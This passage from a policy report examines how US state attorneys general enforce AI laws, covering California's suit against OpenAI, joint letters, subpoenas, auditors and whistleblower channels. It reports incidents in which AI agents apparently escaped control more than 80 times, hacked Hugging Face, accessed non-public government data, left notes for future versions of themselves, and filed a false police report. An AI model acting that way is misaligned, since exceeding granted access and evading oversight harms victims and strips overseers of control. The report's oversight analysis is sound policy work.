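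California Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices. If he wins, his office will need the engineers again. The order could, for example, require OpenAI to shut down escaped agents within ten minutes of an alert. Someone with security training would have to set that deadline and then read the logs for years afterwards to check compliance.

### Whether the state relies on SB 53

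In the caption of the complaint, the state's lawyers cite only the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on ending public nuisances, not SB 53.

SB 53 could still appear in the body of the complaint as the basis for a claim under the Unfair Competition Law. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent" business practices, and the *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* notes that legislators made its language deliberately broad. Under the "unlawful" branch, the state can treat a violation of almost any other law as unfair competition. Lawyers call that other law a predicate, and they don't have to name it in the caption.

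Some of the claims would fit SB 53, since the state alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about safety. But the same facts can support a claim of unfair or fraudulent conduct without SB 53, and an internal policy isn't necessarily part of the safety framework that SB 53 requires a developer to publish and follow.

It is unclear from press accounts of the suit whether the state relies on SB 53 at all. The Associated Press, IBTimes UK and NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* describe the claims without mentioning it. The Los Angeles Times refers only to "unfair" and "fraudulent" practices, which is weak evidence that the "unlawful" branch is not central, since a reporter summarizing 31 pages could easily leave out a predicate.

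If it doesn't, the size of the penalties is unlikely to be the reason. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 losses of control that OpenAI reported as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, while a single violation of SB 53 can cost up to $1 million. More likely reasons are that the general law lets the state ask for an injunction and for OpenAI's profits from the conduct, and doesn't require proof of anything about catastrophic risk.

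### Two ways to read the suit

Supporters of the learning argument can say that consumer lawyers did what the frontier law probably could not. SB 53 most likely didn't require OpenAI to report the attack, yet the AG investigated and sued within four months of the company's announcement. Similarly, after suing OpenAI over harm to users, Florida's AG asked a court to stop the company's work on frontier models unless third parties oversee it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

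A skeptic can reply that the state acted only after others had found the problem. The complaint cites OpenAI's account that it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. OpenAI then announced the attack, and the state opened its formal investigation in September. The state also alleges that OpenAI's models had accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. An official with access to the company's alerts might have noticed that incident and asked questions before the July attack. A consumer-protection office normally lacks that access, however experienced its lawyers are.

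The subpoenas also only weakly support the learning argument. The state says that OpenAI responded with some public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Skill at drafting subpoenas doesn't help much if a company declines to answer. The office did learn that OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times, which NPR reports is more than the company had disclosed publicly. That count is valuable, but without details an engineer can't work out what went wrong.

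Seven weeks is also a short time for a subpoena of this size. Companies often negotiate for months over which records to produce, so some of what the state calls stonewalling may be ordinary delay. The office could have asked a court to enforce the subpoena, but it sued instead, which lets it demand documents in the lawsuit and have a judge settle disputes over them.

It is hard to know how much the earlier child-safety work contributed to the state's lawsuit. Four days before the state sued, several nonprofits without subpoena power filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against five frontier developers under the same consumer law. Two of their examples, an AI agent's attempt to hack a university library and another agent's false report to the Philadelphia police, came from news coverage. If outsiders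 could write such a complaint from public sources, the state could have written one without first dealing with OpenAI for a year.

But filing is the easy part, so the state's experience may matter more from now on. The documents it demands will show whether its lawyers understand how a frontier developer works. It would also help to know how many of the eight lawyers had worked on California's earlier chatbot, social-media or privacy cases. If most of them had, that would directly support the learning argument. Heavy reliance on new hires and outside experts would mean that the office built its frontier capacity separately.

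An AG's office can evidently use its consumer-protection skills against a frontier developer after a public incident, so the supporters' view better fits the evidence so far on punishment. The skeptic's view better fits the evidence on monitoring, because there is little sign that these skills help an office find a problem that neither the developer nor a victim has disclosed.

### OpenAI's reply

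OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged constructively with the AG's office and that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The Vanguard USA reports that, since the attack, OpenAI has published a technical report, commissioned and released an independent one, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards.

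Pusateri is right that the problem isn't confined to OpenAI, since Anthropic and Meta have also said their AI systems broke into places they shouldn't have. This is a better argument against suing only one company than against suing at all, and the state can answer that an office with limited staff has to start with one. Public reports don't replace answers to a subpoena, because the company chooses what goes into them.

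No court has ruled on any of the allegations. A judge could decide that OpenAI's statements about its research were not the kind that deceive consumers, or that the risk of future attacks is too uncertain to be a nuisance.

### How long the skills last

People leave state offices, often for better pay. If 15% of technology staff leave each year, about 61% of today's staff will remain after three years and 44% after five. An office with one technologist would have a 39% chance of losing that person during a three-year case. An office with two would have about an 85% chance of keeping at least one, if their departures are independent. The skills gained in a 2026 chatbot case will therefore be most useful if the frontier case comes soon.

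Thirteen states, about a quarter of the total, will have a new AG in January 2027. Career lawyers usually stay when the AG changes, so the offices should keep most of their technical experience. But the new AG, who decides which cases to bring and whether to replace a technologist who leaves, may be less interested in this work. The offices also lose the departing AG's personal contacts. Bonta's conversations with Altman, for example, would be of little use to a successor who had not taken part in them.

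Colorado will be one of the thirteen because Phil Weiser has served the two terms the state allows. His successor will inherit the technology unit and two new AI laws to enforce, and those laws are a good reason to keep the unit. An AG in a state without such laws could more easily move a similar unit's staff to fraud or opioid cases.

Some experience remains useful when someone leaves. The first lawyer listed on the nonprofits' complaint is Matthew Platkin, who was New Jersey's AG when that state signed the child-safety letter of August 2025. He is now suing some of the same companies for private clients. A former state lawyer could also go to work for a developer, which would then know how the office approaches cases.

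Written work remains after staff leave. A good subpoena, a set of test scripts or an expert's report can help a lawyer who joins five years later, if the office keeps it where people can find it. Court rulings last longest, but present-harm cases rarely produce them because most end in settlements. Texas's agreement with Pieces, for example, produced no ruling on what counts as a deceptive claim about AI.

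California's suit could produce such a decision, though a trial judge's ruling would not bind other courts. A binding precedent would require an appeal, which could take years, and the resulting ruling would bind only California's courts. If the state lost on appeal, the precedent would last as long as one from a win, and it could remove the legal theory that made consumer-protection experience useful against frontier developers.

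## Ways to share or borrow capacity

A state that can't hire enough lawyers and technologists can get help from outside. Its attorney general (AG) can work with other states, hire a private law firm, rely on an auditor paid by the regulated company, or persuade the company's employees to share information. All of these cost less than a full technology unit, but someone in the AG's office still has to understand what these outsiders provide.

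### Three letters to AI companies

The easiest joint action is a letter. A few AGs draft it and others sign it, which takes each of them a few hours and doesn't commit them to anything further.

In December 2025, 42 AGs, from 38 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, wrote to 13 companies about chatbots that flatter users or feed their delusions. They listed several deaths and asked for 16 safeguards, including safety tests before release, independent audits that regulators could review, and protection for employees who raise concerns. They wanted commitments by January 16, 2026. The AGs of Pennsylvania, New Jersey, West Virginia and Massachusetts led the effort (Connecticut Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025). The letter directs replies to four staff members, two in Pennsylvania and two in New Jersey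 (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2025).

A company could therefore answer by email without the public learning what it had promised. The best clue to how satisfied the states were is a subpoena that New York's AG served on OpenAI on June 12, 2026, on behalf of a coalition that included Colorado. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's list of the subpoena's subjects, which includes "model sycophancy", the main complaint in the December letter. New York and Colorado had both signed that letter, so at least some of the signatories evidently wanted documents, whatever OpenAI replied in January.

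The letter to xAI followed on January 23, 2026, and 35 AGs signed it. People had been using the company's chatbot, Grok, to make sexualized images of real people without their consent. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Grok posted 4.4 million images in nine days, of which at least 41%, or about 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. The AGs asked how xAI would stop Grok from making such images, remove the existing ones, act against the users responsible, and let X users control whether Grok could edit their content.

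xAI had already met a group of AGs and introduced some restrictions, which the AGs accepted had apparently reduced the number of images. Those restrictions came before the letter, so the letter can't have caused them, although the meeting may have helped. Ten months later Virginia and Oregon, which had both signed, sued Elon Musk's companies over Grok. One of the defendants, SpaceX's AI subsidiary SpaceXSI, replied that it had acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, according to Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*.

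On August 3, 2026, 15 AGs wrote to OpenAI about its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Writing on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), they asked the company to preserve 11 categories of records, including internal reviews of the attack and notes that agents apparently left for future versions of themselves. They also demanded that OpenAI protect whistleblowers and stop tests that push models toward advanced hacking until it could run them safely. They did not request any records or set a deadline for a reply.

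About two weeks later, OpenAI said it would slow the development of its models while it overhauled its research and training systems, though it had many other reasons to, including the embarrassment of the attack. Alabama, one of the 15, then issued a subpoena of its own. OpenAI responded that it would share a technical report with the relevant authorities and publish its findings, according to Reuters' *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026). Six of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October had also signed the August letter.

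| Letter | Signatories | Known response | What signatories did later |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025, 13 companies | 42 | No public commitments reported | Coalition subpoena to OpenAI, June 2026 |
| January 2026, xAI | 35 | Meeting and partial restrictions, both before the letter | Virginia and Oregon sued, November 2026 |
| August 2026, OpenAI | 15 | Slower development; promise of a technical report | Alabama subpoena, August 2026; six states sued, October 2026 |

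One criticism of such letters is that they are mostly publicity. A law-firm summary on Mondaq notes that most signatories of the xAI letter had not announced a formal investigation of the company, and describes them as using the "power of the pen and press". California had opened an investigation but did not sign the letter.

But a letter can help a later case. After January 2026 xAI could hardly claim that nobody had told it about the problem, which matters under laws that punish knowing violations more severely. A request to preserve records has a more direct effect. If OpenAI deleted its monitoring logs after receiving one, a judge in a later lawsuit could penalize it, for example by telling the jury to assume that the logs would have hurt the company's case. An office can send such a request without having an engineer of its own, and so save evidence for engineers elsewhere to examine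 later.

The August letter also shows how partisanship limits joint work. AGs from both parties signed the earlier letters, but all 15 who signed in August were Republicans (Mack 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). California, New York and Illinois, the states with frontier laws, did not sign. California opened its own investigation in September, so at least two states were separately asking OpenAI for records of the same attack.

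### How a lead state investigates for others

In a multistate investigation, one state or a small committee usually does most of the work. The lead state sends a subpoena under its own consumer-protection statute and receives the documents. Other states sign a confidentiality agreement to see the documents, and they join regular calls. The committee questions the company's witnesses, hires experts and negotiates. If the company settles, each state usually files its own version of the agreement under its own law.

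New York's subpoena to OpenAI seems to follow this pattern. It covers advertising, efforts to keep users engaged, health data, and the treatment of minors and older people (PYMNTS, *OpenAI’s Impact on Users Facing State AG Scrutiny*, 2026). OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the states (The Indian Express, *US state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI*). A state with no technologist can join the investigation and benefit from the questions New York's technology bureau knows to ask.

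In the earlier example of a 1,000-hour chatbot case, 700 hours went to understanding the product. Twenty states each working alone on such a case would spend 20,000 hours in total. If they shared the 700 hours of product work, and each spent 300 hours on its own law and 50 on calls and drafts, the total would be 700 + 20 × 300 + 20 × 50 = 7,700 hours, or 385 per state.

The Virginia attorney general's office told JCOTS, the state's technology commission, that each state's legal framework and requirements can slow or complicate joint work. In the example, if differences between the laws raised each state's part from 300 hours to 450, the total would rise to 10,700 hours. The states would still save almost half the work, but the delay could be worse than the extra hours. If one state has a 60-day cure period and another has none, the coalition must either wait or let one member sue first.

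States can avoid some of this by coordinating without merging their cases. Virginia and Oregon filed their Grok suits on the same day against several of the same companies, each under its own consumer-protection statute. Neither needs the other's approval to settle or go to trial. But each must pay for its own trial, and the companies' lawyers can look for the weaker case.

A company may also use a joint negotiation to settle cheaply with all the states. The lead states have spent the most and want to finish, while the others have seen little of the evidence and will probably accept what the leads recommend. A state that thinks the terms are too weak can refuse to sign, but then it must litigate alone. The threat of a separate lawsuit is more credible if at least one large state stays outside the coalition, as California did with the xAI letter.

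#### Sharing the readers of frontier reports

For frontier laws, the coalition could currently include only California, New York and Illinois, but their nearly identical statutes make them unusually well suited to sharing. By the rough estimate given earlier, thoroughly checking eight developers every year would take about 13 people and $3.3 million. Three separate teams would need about 39 people and $9.8 million in total, while a shared team would cost each state about $1.1 million.

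Confidentiality makes it difficult for states to share incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to "appropriate state agencies", which a cautious lawyer could read as California agencies only. Developers could object that each additional reader might leak security details. The states could start by sharing a biologist and a security engineer, who would read each state's copies under that state's rules. No documents would have to pass between states, although the experts would have to be careful about what they repeated. Developers might prefer this arrangement because they would answer one set of technical questions instead of three.

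### Standing bodies

A standing body keeps confidentiality agreements and contacts in place between cases. A coalition formed for one case breaks up when the case ends, so the next coalition has to set them up again.

California's privacy agency and seven AGs announced the Consortium of Privacy Regulators in April 2025. The seven were the AGs of California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Indiana, New Jersey and Oregon. Minnesota and New Hampshire joined later that year. Members meet regularly, share expertise and coordinate investigations. In September 2025, the California agency and the AGs of California, Colorado and Connecticut jointly contacted businesses that seemed to be ignoring a browser signal people use to opt out of the sale of their data.

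That check suited joint work well because an investigator can visit a website with the signal switched on and see whether the site still shares data, and the result is useful in every state whose law requires companies to honor the signal. Offices could check a chatbot's disclosures or crisis referrals in the same way. The consortium requires little from members beyond staff time, but it gives them no new money or powers. It also offers little help with frontier models, because privacy investigators are no more likely than other consumer lawyers to know how to test one.

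The Attorney General Alliance set up an AI task force in November 2025. Jeff Jackson, the Democratic AG of North Carolina, and Derek Brown, the Republican AG of Utah, chair the task force. According to Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General Announce AI Task Force*, the group will bring in experts to keep AGs informed, develop "basic safeguards" for the industry and provide a forum for coordination. Its partners include OpenAI and Microsoft, and it first met in January 2026.

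The partnership is useful because few AGs' offices employ anyone who has worked on a large AI model. An engineer from OpenAI could explain in an afternoon which logs a developer keeps, how it replaces one version of a model with another, and why a filter misses some suicidal statements. A lawyer who knew this would write a better subpoena to any developer, including OpenAI.

The conflict of interest is just as real. The December letter was addressed to both partners, and since then OpenAI has received a coalition subpoena and been sued by at least ten states. A company in this position gains from learning what worries AGs and how much they understand. It gains more if it can influence the safeguards the task force recommends, because a judge may later treat them as a description of reasonable conduct. For example, if OpenAI's filter caught 98% of suicidal statements, a competitor's caught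 99.5%, and the task force recommended a minimum of 98%, OpenAI's lawyers could cite that minimum in court as evidence that its filter was reasonable.

So far there is little sign that the partnership has silenced anyone. Brown signed both the December letter and the August demand to OpenAI. But it would be harder to notice if the partnership led to weaker safeguards than if someone stopped signing such letters.

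The knowledge gained seems worthwhile if AGs keep the companies out of decisions about standards. Companies could teach the sessions on how the technology works, while independent researchers draft the safeguards and the task force publishes every comment from a company. Lawyers investigating a partner should also stay out of meetings with it. These precautions would cost almost nothing but would probably make the partnership less attractive to OpenAI and Microsoft.

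### Outside lawyers and penalty money

An AG can hire a private law firm on a contingency fee, where the firm takes a share of whatever the state recovers and gets nothing if the state loses. Many states hired firms this way to sue tobacco companies in the 1990s. An office with five technology lawyers could add 20 more for one large case without asking the legislature for money, and the firm often pays for the experts too.

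A firm paid only a share of the recovery has to choose cases where its expected fee covers its costs. For example, a firm that would get 20% of the recovery, expects to spend $3 million over three years and thinks it has a 50% chance of winning would break even on average only if a win brought in at least $30 million (0.5 × 0.2 × $30 million = $3 million).

| Case, if the state recovers the full amount | Recovery | Firm's 20% | Average fee at a 50% chance |
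|---|---|---|---|
| One violation of a frontier law | $1 million | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| A year's violation of New York's companion-chatbot law | $5.5 million | $1.1 million | $550,000 |
| Ten violations of New York's frontier law | $28 million | $5.6 million | $2.8 million |
| A case as large as Texas's against Meta | $1.4 billion | $280 million | $140 million |

On these assumptions, even ten violations of New York's frontier law at the maximum penalty wouldn't quite pay for the work. Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make sexual images of real people is more attractive to a firm, which would need only 60 violations at $500,000 each to reach $30 million. Monitoring brings in no money. If a lawyer spends three months reading a developer's safety records and finds them accurate, the state has learned something valuable, but there is no recovery to share.

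Contingency fees also give a law firm with a financial stake a part in using the state's power, and the firm may press for money when an injunction would serve the public better. In *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2010), a public-nuisance case about lead paint, the California Supreme Court allowed such arrangements if government lawyers keep control of the case. That condition is sensible, but it limits how much capacity the state can borrow, because a government lawyer has to understand the evidence well enough to overrule the firm, for example by accepting a settlement with strict testing duties and a small payment.

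An office can use a private firm for monitoring if it pays the firm by the hour or a fixed fee. This removes the firm's reason to pursue large recoveries, but the money has to come from the budget, and the state may do better to hire an employee.

Penalty funding is similar, except that the money pays the office's own staff. Some states, including California, put penalties into a fund for later consumer cases. An office that wins a large case can then hire people without waiting for the legislature, and the companies that broke the law pay for enforcement. But the fund shrinks when companies obey the law. A monitoring team that gets developers to stop filing misleading reports will bring in no penalties, and may look like a waste of money to whoever manages the fund.

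The money states recover in large cases doesn't necessarily fund enforcement. Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2025) reports that a court approved the bankruptcy plan of Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin. The plan includes a $7.4 billion settlement with a bipartisan coalition of AGs, and the money is for addiction treatment, prevention and recovery. Few people would want AGs to keep that money, or the money from a settlement with a chatbot company over the deaths of children.

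Legislatures can correct the bias by reserving part of the fund for monitoring, whether or not it produces cases. Annual fees from developers, which New York will use to fund its frontier office, are better still because they don't depend on anyone breaking the law. Penalty funding works fairly well for chatbots and hiring software, where violations are common and often easy to count.

### Private auditors

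From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly audits at their own expense. The audits will give the state the work of engineers it could not afford to hire. The auditor also works inside the company and can see records that an attorney general would have to subpoena.

However, the developer also picks the auditor. An audit firm that earns 40% of its income from one developer will be reluctant to report that the developer has broken the law. Only a few companies need frontier audits, so an auditor that loses one client may not find another. Auditors of chatbots under California's SB 1119 should have more potential clients and depend less on each one, but they may still compete for business by being lenient.

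Auditors have some reason to be honest, because an audit helps a developer only while people trust the auditor, and an auditor who signs a false report could be sued. But both incentives depend on someone finding the errors. In New York City, the state Comptroller's staff found problems with the independence of hiring-software auditors more than two years after the law took effect.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a way to make auditors more truthful in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories there had to hire and pay auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people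 repeat some of the measurements. These auditors' reports became much more truthful, and those factories cut their pollution.

Illinois could copy this by collecting the audit fees from developers and assigning the auditors itself, although the legislature would have to change the act. But AI audits depend more on judgment than chimney measurements do, since engineers can all use the same instrument. Two AI auditors may honestly disagree about whether a model's safeguards match a vague promise in the developer's framework. There may also be too few qualified auditors to assign them at random.

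California's legislature has considered two bills on private oversight. Under a 2025 version of one, SB 813, the attorney general (AG) would approve private organizations to certify AI models, and a developer could use the certificate as a defense if someone sued over an injury. That defense would give developers a strong reason to submit to checks. But developers would choose among the approved organizations, which would be tempted to compete by being lenient. An injured person could then lose a lawsuit because an organization had certified a model it should have rejected. The AG could withdraw an organization's approval, but would first have to work out that its tests were poor, which takes much the same expertise as running them.

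A 2025 version of AB 1405 is more modest. It would require AI auditors to enroll with a state agency, which would publish a register and accept complaints about auditors' misconduct. This would help an AG see, for instance, that one auditor had approved six companies later caught in violations. A register costs little to run and would be useful for hiring software and chatbots as well as frontier models. But registration doesn't show that an auditor is competent, and the public can't complain about problems in confidential audits because it can't read them.

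Under any of these arrangements, the state still needs someone who can judge an audit. That person should be able to tell which tests the auditor left out, whether it tested the version of the model that the company released, and whether its evidence supports its conclusions. The state needs at least one engineer for this, but far fewer than it would need to do the audits itself.

The state could also repeat a small sample of the auditor's work. Suppose an audit contains 50 findings and ten of them are wrong. If a state engineer rechecks five at random, the chance of catching at least one error is about 69%. At 20 hours per finding, doing this for eight developers would take 800 hours a year, less than half of one person's time. But the engineer would need the underlying records, and Illinois is only guaranteed a redacted report. To get more, the AG might have to issue a subpoena.

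### Employees who report violations

Employees are often a state's best source of information about a company, and the least expensive. In September 2026, New York issued an alert directing workers at AI companies to a confidential online portal. According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, the AG's office can already act on such reports under the SHIELD Act, the state's data-security law, and says it will use a federal law against computer hacking. From January 2027 it can also use the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law, but it could act on an October 2026 report of a hidden security failure without waiting for that date.

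California's SB 53 relies partly on reporting inside the company. Large frontier developers must give employees who manage serious safety risks an anonymous way to report a danger or a violation, and must update the employee each month on their response. Reports must reach the company's officers and directors every quarter. A director who has read a warning can't later claim ignorance, so the channel may lead the company to fix a problem before the state learns of it. An employee who doesn't trust the channel can go to the AG, and SB 53 prohibits the company from retaliating.

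A portal costs little to run, but someone has to read the reports it receives. Suppose 200 arrive in a year, each takes two hours to assess, and five need another 100 hours each. That adds up to 900 hours, or half a person's working year. Without a technologist, the office may dismiss a serious report because it is full of jargon, or spend weeks on a trivial one because it sounds alarming.

Companies can fairly object that some of these reports will be wrong and a few will come from people with a grudge. An office can therefore treat a report as a reason to ask for particular records. If an engineer writes that her team ran a dangerous-capability test five times and published only the best result, the AG can demand the logs of all five runs. Her motives won't matter much, because the AG can check her claim against the logs.

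Employee reports are especially useful for enforcing frontier laws, because a violation may leave no trace outside the company. For chatbots and hiring software, employees add to what complaints and tests can show. For example, a test can reveal that a chatbot missed a suicidal statement, and an employee can tell the state that managers had already rejected a cheap fix.

The bigger problem is that too few people may come forward. An engineer who reports her employer risks her career and perhaps a large amount of stock, even if the law forbids retaliation. To encourage reports, the federal Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. A state could do the same, but California's frontier law limits penalties to $1 million per violation, so a reward at those rates would be at most $300,000 per violation. That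 may not be enough to persuade someone with several million dollars in unsold shares. Higher penalties would let the state offer larger rewards, which would probably bring in more information than hiring another lawyer.
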